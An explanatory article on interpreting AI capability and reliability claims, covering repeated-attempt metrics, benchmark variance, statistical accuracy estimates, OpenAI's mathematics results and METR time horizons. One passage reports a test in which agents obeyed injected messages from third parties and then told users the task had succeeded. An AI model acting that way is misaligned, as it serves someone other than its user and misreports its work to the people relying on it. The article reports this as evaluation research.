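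| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 50% | 99.9% |
| pass^10 | 50% | 0.1% |

The coin-flip model has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of failing a task ten times in a row, and the same chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The claim "The model can do half of these tasks" is true of the all-or-nothing model. The coin-flip model can do nearly all of them if one success in ten attempts is enough, and almost none if all ten must succeed.

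Real models fall somewhere in between. In Li and colleagues' test of office work, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly the same pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra completed over three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts.

### Deciding what to delegate

A manager who uses the all-or-nothing model can learn which tasks it can do by trying each one once. Staff can then give the model the tasks it completed, without checking every result, and do the others themselves. Retrying a failed task wastes money. But the trial helps only with tasks that recur. If every task is new, the chance of failure is 50% with either model, unless the manager can recognise in advance which tasks the all-or-nothing model will solve.

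The coin-flip model, which has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task, always needs its work checked. It is still worth trying on any task where checking is easy and a failure does no harm, because it needs two attempts on average and only about 6% of tasks take more than four. But a job made up of ten such tasks in a row will go right only about once in 1,000 times.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. Programmers have widely adopted coding assistants that make mistakes, because they can reject a bad suggestion. Nobody reviews a customer service agent's work before it reaches the customer. The paper says that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous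 system.

### How far a single-run score moves

Both models score about 50%, so distinguishing them takes a second run of the benchmark. The all-or-nothing model repeats its results exactly, while the coin-flip model's result changes on about half the tasks. These changes have little effect on the total score because the lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the coin-flip model's score has a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points. A steady score is therefore no evidence that a model is reliable on any particular task.

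A difference of a couple of percentage points matters when people compare models. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, with ten runs of all 500 tasks for each of the 12 combinations. The standard deviation between runs of the same combination ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. In one combination, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, but its runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

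Lowering the temperature to zero did not solve the problem. For Qwen3-32B in the other scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. A temperature of zero can also make the agent worse. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in that scaffold.

The remedy is to run the benchmark more often. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level and with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points:

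| Real difference between two agents | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

These numbers are for a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, the variance of the score would be five times as large, and testers would need about five times as many runs.

### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure, outcome consistency, of how much repeated attempts at a task agree. For a task with observed success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if all attempts have the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. A benchmark's outcome consistency is the average over its tasks.

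The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting that from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². This is also the chance that two independent attempts have the same result minus the chance that they differ.

For the four tasks from the start, the average is 0.60:

| Task | Successful attempts | p | (2p − 1)² |
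|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Task D counts as fully consistent because the model always fails it, and C scores higher than B because the model is closer to always failing it. The all-or-nothing model and a model that never solves anything both score 1. High outcome consistency therefore means only that the next attempt at a task will probably have the same result as the last one.

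This affects rankings in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results. The least accurate of its 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of attempts but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. An agent's average success rate also sets a minimum for its outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts can't score below 0.36, the score it gets if its chance of success is 80% on every task, whereas an agent at 50% can score 0. Outcome consistency is therefore not entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way.

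Four readers pointed out a mistake in an earlier version of the formula, which used an estimate of variance meant for inferring the spread of a larger population from a sample. Every task with mixed results scored 0, so the measure was the share of tasks on which all attempts agreed. Under that version, the four tasks would have scored 0.50 overall. The corrected formula describes the attempts the testers made, which Princeton says was the aim. It still overstates how consistent further attempts would be when the testers made only a few. With five attempts per task, the coin-flip model would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

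### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require steps such as browsing the web and reading files, and the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. They kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available.

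Outcome consistency is one of 12 metrics, which they group under four headings borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Heading | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3 metrics) | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users word their instructions differently |
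| Predictability (3 metrics) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety (2 metrics) | How often the agent breaks rules, such as a duty to check a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

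The main finding is that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the figures for two OpenAI models released about four months apart:

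| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Most of GPT-5.5's gain in overall reliability came from predictability. On GAIA, the model was no more reliable than its predecessor. Its consistency there was only 0.61, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, so an agent's consistency depends heavily on the kind of task.

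The comparison between accuracy and reliability is not clear-cut, because the two have different scales. Twelve of the 15 agents already score at least 0.95 on withstanding tool failures, so they have almost no room to improve on that measure. An agent can also become less consistent as it gets better. If its success rate on a task rises from 0 to 0.5, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. This may partly explain why smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but they note that some models are more consistent on hard tasks, probably because those models keep failing them. In *New Paper*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of the preprint, the researchers called their findings tentative and hoped they would help explain why agents have changed the economy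 only gradually while doing so well on benchmarks.

An agent's confidence is useful for delegation if it is higher when the agent has succeeded than when it has failed. A manager could then accept the confident answers and check the others. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which of its answers to check.

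### The same task in different words

Prompt robustness, the metric for reworded instructions, varied more between agents than the other two robustness metrics. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on these versions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

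Across the two benchmarks, the agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96, and only two reached 0.95. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, and GPT-5.5 lost none, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. On GAIA, several models lost much more. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading has little effect on an airline agent because it has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent on the open web may search for something else entirely.

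It is hard to reword a task without changing it. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version asks about Paris instead, which saves the agent a step. The prompt robustness ratio can also hide changes on individual tasks. If the new wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve, but the agent also solves ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1.

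### What "reliability" means here

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say that this definition doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. It is often unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule. Nobody can list all the requests an agent will receive, and the software and data around it keep changing. They therefore present their metrics as a working way to measure reliability, not as a new definition. After reviewers commented, they considered changing the paper's title to make this clear, but kept it because the preprint was already in circulation.

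These difficulties mostly disappear for a single benchmark task, where the tester fixes the criterion for success and the setting. Reliability under the engineering definition is then the probability p of success on one attempt, or p^k for success on k attempts in a row, as in pass^k. An agent that always fails a task therefore has a reliability of zero on it, although its outcome consistency is 1.

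One objection that Rabanser and colleagues answer is that measuring reliability separately from accuracy is redundant, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They accept this for a perfect model but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, since an agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81. But even then it matters whether the failures are all on the same few tasks or could happen on any task.

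The other objection is that people don't always want consistency. Someone who asks for ideas would be disappointed to get the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each metric to suit their purpose, or leave it out. This is reasonable, but it means no single overall reliability score will suit everyone.

### Capability and reliability bands

When a model's score falls, the model may have stopped solving some tasks, or it may still solve them but less often. Laban and colleagues separate a loss of aptitude (how well a model does at its best) from an increase in unreliability (how much its results vary). *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) makes a similar distinction with a band for each model. The band runs from a floor, the share of tasks the model solves on every attempt, to a ceiling, the share it solves at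 least once.

They illustrate this with ten tasks and four attempts at each. The model starts with a pass rate of 90%, which then falls to 60% in one of three ways:

| Results on ten tasks | Pass rate | Floor | Ceiling | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: nine always solved, one never | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| Capability drops: six always solved, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
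| Reliability drops: six solved three times, three solved twice, one never | 60% | 0% | 90% | 0.25 |
| Both drop: three always solved, two solved three times, three solved twice, two never | 60% | 30% | 80% | 0.55 |

Outcome consistency, which Lia and Dipta don't use, is the same in the first two rows even though the model has lost three tasks. The floor and ceiling together show the difference.

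Lia and Dipta then measured the bands of 13 models on 618 tasks in simulated apps, including ones for email, payments and shopping. Each model attempted every task four times in a normal version of the apps and four times in a version with up to four hazards. The hazards were a message in which someone other than the user asks to change the task, a misleading request hidden in a record, a request that involves an app outside the task, and an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through.

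The ceiling fell for all 13 models, and each of them lost more capability than reliability. For 12 of the 13, the best of four attempts with hazards did worse than a single attempt without them. The strongest and the weakest model show two different patterns:

| Model and version | Pass rate | Ceiling | Width of the band (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol, normal | 92.5% | 96.1% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, hazards | 29.5% | 44.0% | 27 |
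| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, normal | 33.1% | 64.9% | 57 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, hazards | 14.2% | 32.5% | 31 |

The bands of the five strongest models widened, so these models became less reliable as well as less capable. The bands of the eight weaker models narrowed, but this does not mean that those models became more dependable. Their ceilings came down, while their floors were already low and had little room to fall.

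The measured size of a capability loss depends partly on the number of attempts. If a model's success probability on a task falls from 1 to 0.2, it has a 41% chance of failing all four attempts, which would count as a loss of capability. With 20 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the same change would count as a loss of reliability. Bands are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of attempts.

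"Capability" may also be the wrong word for some of what the models lost. The most damaging hazard was the message asking for a change to the task, which on its own removed an average of 42% of a model's successes. In about half the runs where an agent read such a message, it did what the message asked and told the user the task had succeeded. An agent that sets the password a friend suggested, instead of the one the user picked, could presumably have set either. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such a run may provide little evidence about whether the agent can do the user's task, because the agent was trying to do a different one.

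## Which tasks the claim covers

People test a model on particular tasks and then make claims about a kind of task, such as "the model can solve calculus problems". Suppose a model has solved 60 of the 100 problems in a calculus exam, and everyone agrees on what counts as solving one. The claim can still mean at least four things:

| "The model can solve calculus problems" | What it requires | After the exam |
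|---|---|---|
| Some problem | It solves at least one calculus problem | True |
| These listed problems | It solves every problem on a stated list | True of the 60 it solved, false of the whole exam |
| Most problems of the kind | It solves more than half of calculus problems in general | Probably true, if the exam is typical |
| Any problem of the kind | It solves every calculus problem, taken one at a time | False |

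A model that can solve every problem of a given kind can solve most of them, and one that can solve most can solve some. Success on a list of such problems implies only that the model can solve some problems of that kind, because the listed problems may be unusually easy or their answers may have been in the training data.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things a benchmark score may measure. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions similar to those in the benchmark.

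The average score is a reasonable estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but it is less certain for generalized accuracy. The uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from the model's variation between attempts, so testers can make it as small as they like by repeating the test. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions the writers happened to choose. Another 100 questions might have been easier, and testers can't find that out by repeating the same 100.

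Suppose the model's success probability p is 0.9 on half of all calculus problems and 0.3 on the other half, and the exam has the same mixture. Its accuracy is then 60% by either definition. Two quantities determine how precisely a tester can estimate it:

- W, the within-question variance, is the average of p(1 − p). Here it is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15.
- B, the between-question variance, is the variance of p from one question to another. Each p is 0.3 away from the average, so B is 0.3² = 0.09.

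With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard error is √(W/nk) for benchmark accuracy and √(B/n + W/nk) for generalized accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score:

| Questions | Attempts at each | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 60% ± 7.6 points | 60% ± 9.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 60% ± 2.4 | 60% ± 6.4 |
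| 100 | 1,000 | 60% ± 0.2 | 60% ± 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 60% ± 2.4 | 60% ± 3.0 |

Ten attempts at each of 100 questions take about as much compute as one attempt at each of 1,000 questions, and measure accuracy on the benchmark with the same precision. The 1,000 different questions are much better evidence for a claim about calculus problems in general.

Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. With one attempt per question, it would give ±9.6 points for both kinds of accuracy. A tester with only those results couldn't calculate the narrower interval, because a model with p = 0.6 on every question would produce the same pattern of passes and failures.

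The choice of target can also affect whether we can conclude that one model is better than another. If each model has intervals like those for ten attempts at 100 questions, a five-point lead is statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Comparing the models question by question might narrow the interval for the difference in generalized accuracy, since both face the same questions.

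### What the mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues also use a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d, where p is the AI model's chance of answering the question correctly. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. A wide curve means that success depends heavily on the question.

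They applied it to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on the method's assumptions, which testers can only partly check.

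The method also separates variation between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables of data) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are logically valid). Their results on the table problems varied less when they repeated a question than their results on the logic problems did, but varied more from one question to another.

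So the same 83% supports different claims. The AI models were closer to the all-or-nothing pattern on the table problems and closer to the coin-flip pattern, where the chance of success is the same on every task, on the logic problems. To get a more precise score for table problems in general, a tester would have to write more of them.

The statistics don't determine which questions count as "similar". Nobody drew GPQA-Diamond at random from a list of all science questions, although the calculation treats the benchmark as a random draw from some larger population. Familiar descriptions of a kind of problem may not help much either. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty labels, such as "undergraduate" or "expert", were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. "It can solve undergraduate problems but not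 expert ones" may therefore be a poor description of what a model can do.

### Can a finite test show that a model solves any problem of a kind?

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask what a tester who sees only a model's answers can establish about a whole family of tasks from a limited number of them. They find a sharp difference between what the tester can establish about average performance and about correctness on every task.

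Testers can estimate a model's average performance on a family of tasks from a random sample, regardless of how the model works or how large the family is. If a model passes 1,000 tasks drawn at random, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of the family, because a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 1,000 less than 5% of the time.

Averages are harder to estimate when groups of users bring different mixtures of tasks and the tester wants an accurate figure for each group. If the groups have no tasks in common, the tester must test each separately, so 100 times as many groups need about 100 times as many tests. Finding only the worst group's failure rate takes about as many. If the mixtures overlap, the tester can use one set of tests for all the groups and weight the results to match each group's mixture. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of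 tests then grows with (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε², where m is the number of groups, ε the permitted error, δ the permitted chance of exceeding it, and V a measure of how little the mixtures overlap. If each group draws evenly on a different half of a shared pool of tasks, V is at most 1 for any number of groups, and going from 10 groups to 1,000 multiplies this bound by at most three.

But no comparable guarantee exists for correctness on every task. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Suppose one version is always right and another is wrong only on a block of 4.6 billion consecutive inputs, whose location the tester doesn't know. A billion tests have at most about a 25% chance of hitting that block, so the faulty version will usually pass them all, as the correct one does.

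Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for Boolean circuits, which are simple models of computer programs. Suppose a tester runs T tests on a circuit with n-bit inputs and wants to estimate the number of failures to within M. If T × (2M + 1) is at most 2ⁿ⁻², no method of choosing tests can do this with a probability of two thirds for every circuit up to a given size. This holds even if the tester uses earlier results to choose each test. It also holds when the circuits are kept fairly small, because a circuit needs only two comparisons to recognise whether an input lies in the faulty block.

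The block contains only one input in four billion, so a user adding random numbers would almost never notice it. A claim that the program can add almost any pair of numbers would be well supported. The theorem matters more to people who worry about a deliberate backdoor or a rare but disastrous failure. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but prove them only for circuits.

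Knowing how the program works can remove the limit. Suppose the tester knows that a program computes a parity function, which checks whether the number of 1s in certain positions of its input is odd, but doesn't know whether it uses the right positions. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong program would pass 20 random tests less than once in a million times. For most programs, a claim that they can solve *any* problem of a kind needs a proof about the code or other evidence about its structure, but one reproducible failure is enough to refute it.

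### "The model solves olympiad problems"

Many capability claims, such as "the model solves olympiad problems", contain no word like "some", "most" or "any". Linguists call sentences like this generics. A generic can be true despite exceptions, and no fixed percentage of cases makes it true. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only adult females do, whereas "books are paperbacks" sounds false even if most books are. A generic can also describe what something is for, so "this machine peels oranges" may be true of a machine that has never peeled one.

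Readers tend to assume a generic applies to more cases than people require to judge it true. In 2010, the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman published experiments with sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers". People given only the sentence took it to mean that nearly all lorches have purple feathers. But people told that only 10% or 30% of lorches had them often still judged the sentence true. They were also more willing to accept generics about dangerous or distinctive properties.

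If claims about AI work the same way, a journalist who knows that a model solved three out of ten olympiad problems may think it fair to write that the model solves olympiad problems, and readers will assume that it solves nearly all of them. A warning such as "models leak passwords" may seem true even if models leak them less often than that.

Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues reported in 2019 that 89% of 1,149 psychology articles used at least one generic statement to describe their results. In their experiments, readers judged findings in generic language to be more important and more generalizable than similar findings in more specific language. An author can avoid the problem by giving the number of tasks solved and the set they came from, for example "the model solved 30 of the 36 problems in this set".

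### OpenAI's 372 results in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9.3% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and has solved special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it was given.

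What the release shows depends on which problems the claim covers, and for one reading it also depends on how many problems OpenAI tried:

| "The model can solve open problems" | 372 of 4,000 (actual) | If it had been 372 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Some open problem | True | True |
| All the problems in the release | False (63% fully solved) | False (63% fully solved) |
| Most problems like those posed | False | True |
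| Any open problem | False | False |

On the existential reading, one correct proof makes the claim true, and the release contains many that a computer has checked. One of them shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The result is equally impressive whether the model failed on ten other problems or 10,000.

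It also shows that the count depends on how one names the problems. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the nontrivial zeros at a real part of 1/2, so the proof completely solves one problem but only makes progress on this more famous one.

A mathematician who wants a particular problem solved needs the success rate. If the problem resembles those that OpenAI posed, the chance of a full solution or some progress is about one in eleven. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so further attempts might well raise that chance.

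The 9.3% figure is hard to apply to other problems mainly because the rate changes with the list. Sampling error matters less, because with 4,000 problems the 95% interval is only about 0.9 points on either side. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems as ranked by AI systems, or 18% of that list. They also note that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. The two rates could both be right if they describe different sets of problems.

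In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematics papers mention them, so the list doesn't depend on what a company chose to try. Between May and the start of December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, resolved 95 of the top 300, including five of the top ten. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians resolved about 1% of such problems per year. The 95 results come from several laboratories with different models and budgets, so they show what somebody has managed to do with some AI system, not the chance that a particular model solves a problem when asked.

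The solved problems are also quite varied. Explicit counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results on Binder's list, compared with a quarter of those by people over the previous decade. In OpenAI's release, the share is 21%. If AI models were mainly good at finding counterexamples, as some people had suspected, "can solve open problems" would be too broad a description.

### Reporting the problems a model failed to solve

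OpenAI's earlier announcements gave less information. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no information on how many problems the company had spent money on without getting a solution. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2%.

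The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in September that there was no clear boundary between problems feasible for AI and problems hard for it. He attributed this partly to the speed of change and partly to AI companies' refusal to disclose their negative results. He had no doubt that hard problems remain, since there is no limit to how difficult a problem can be and some are undecidable. For the same reasons, "the model can solve any open problem" is unlikely ever to be true of any model.

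Later that month, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) set out recommendations from an independent group of mathematicians, based on more than 600 survey replies. It recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once publish a document explaining how many problems of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve, and how it chose the problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the October release, says the company drew on this advice and published statistics on the number of problems attempted.

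The number of problems attempted also affects the cost per solution. Binder estimates that the computation for a successful solution cost about $110 on average, based on nine problems and excluding outliers such as Navier–Stokes. If failed attempts cost the same and one in eleven problems yields a result, each result costs about $1,200. A laboratory that reported only its successes would understate the cost per result by a factor of eleven.

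How a laboratory chooses its problems matters because it may have reason to expect success on some of them. OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. It then ran its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem is evidence that it is within reach, so a success rate on problems chosen this way may overstate how well the model would do on problems that nobody is close to solving.

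## Three ways time enters a capability claim

Even when it is clear which problems a capability claim covers, the claim can depend on time in three ways. It may be about one occasion or about the model in general. It may be true of one version of the model and false of the next. And it may hold for short tasks but not for long ones.

### Now, or in general

Someone who asks a chatbot "Can you search the web?" may want to know whether it can search in this conversation or whether the product has the feature at all. If the user has switched search off, the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. This is again the difference between specific and generic ability. Like the tennis player without a racquet, a model may have a generic ability that it can't use at the moment, because the service is down, the user has reached a usage limit, or the conversation is already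 as long as the model can take in.

Test results nearly always describe the model in general. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that METR often has to restart test runs because its own software has broken. Restarting is sensible because a broken server isn't evidence about the model. But such failures do affect users. If a model succeeds on 90% of attempts and the service is down 5% of the time, the user gets a result on only 85.5% of requests.

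### Which version of the model

OpenAI has used the name "GPT-4" for several models. It gave each a dated label, such as 0314 for the snapshot of 14 March 2023 and 1106 for that of 6 November. Software that requests a dated snapshot gets the same weights until OpenAI retires that snapshot. Software that requests the latest version, like most people who use a chat app, gets whatever the company currently serves under that name. A company can also change the hidden instructions, the filters or the software that runs the model without changing the dated label. Unannounced changes are called silent updates.

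Some changes are accidents. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three bugs in its serving software had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one of the bugs sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, although the model's name and weights stayed the same throughout.

The best-known report of a decline dates from July 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems and counted how many replies ran as code without editing. The share fell from 52% to 10% because the June snapshot had started to put formatting marks around its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code, but they cause an error if a program tries to run the whole reply. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June snapshot scored 70% and the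 March one still scored 52%. Many people had taken the original drop to mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

So "GPT-4 can no longer solve these problems" was true for a company whose software ran the replies directly, but false for a person who copied the code out of the chat window. The same report found that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March snapshot called nearly all of them prime and the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite, which showed that GPT-4's usual answer had changed but neither snapshot could do the task.

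Ordinary variation between runs can also look like an update. Suppose a model has a two-thirds chance of success on each of a benchmark's 100 tasks. Scores from two runs will differ by seven or more about a third of the time, even if nothing has changed. A user who sees a score of 70 in March and 63 in June therefore has little evidence of a decline. The user can check for a real change by running the old and new snapshots side by side, several times each, but only while the old one is still available. When METR updated its tests in January 2026, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

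A published result may also describe a version that few people used. On 9 November 2026, METR (2026) published its conclusions about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The conclusions dated from 23 September and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR states all this at the top of its summary. A newspaper that wrote "METR finds that Mythos 5.2 can do X" would omit the date and the snapshot.

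### How METR measures the length of tasks a model can do

A model that can fix a small bug may be unable to build the program that contains it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure for this, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's method has five steps:

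1. Collect tasks that software can score automatically. The version from January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. Run the model on every task, usually six times, and check the runs for cheating.
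4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

The second step is less reliable than it sounds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that it used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks with no valid human time. Such estimates are most common for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

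The curve in the fourth step is logistic. It assumes that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^b, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. A task of length h therefore has even odds, and each doubling of the length divides the odds by 2^b. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Here p is an average over tasks of the same length, so it can hide large differences between them. Nguyen and Fithian write the same curve with a slope β per doubling of task length, so b = β/ln 2, or about 1.44β.

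### GPT-5's horizons at 50% and 80%

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to readers of the forum LessWrong. These two numbers are enough to work out the slope. At p = 0.8, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so 25 = 137 × 0.25^(1/b). This gives 1/b ≈ 1.23 and b ≈ 0.81, and the formula then gives the horizon at other success rates:

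| Success rate | Calculation (minutes) | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 137 × 4^1.23 | about 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 137 × 1^1.23 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 137 × 0.25^1.23 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 137 × 0.11^1.23 | about 9 minutes |

The claim that GPT-5 can do tasks that take a person two hours is true if half the attempts have to succeed. If nine out of ten have to succeed, the claim is true only for tasks that take a person nine minutes. METR's newer set of tasks raised the 50% horizon to 214 minutes. If the slope stayed the same, the 80% horizon would now be about 39 minutes.

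The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. A METR note by one of the measure's main developers explains that a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates independently. If GPT-5 improved only on very long tasks, and the best fit moved to h = 160 minutes and b = 0.7, its 80% horizon would fall from 25 to 22 minutes, even though it did no worse on any short task.

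### Half the tasks, or half the attempts?

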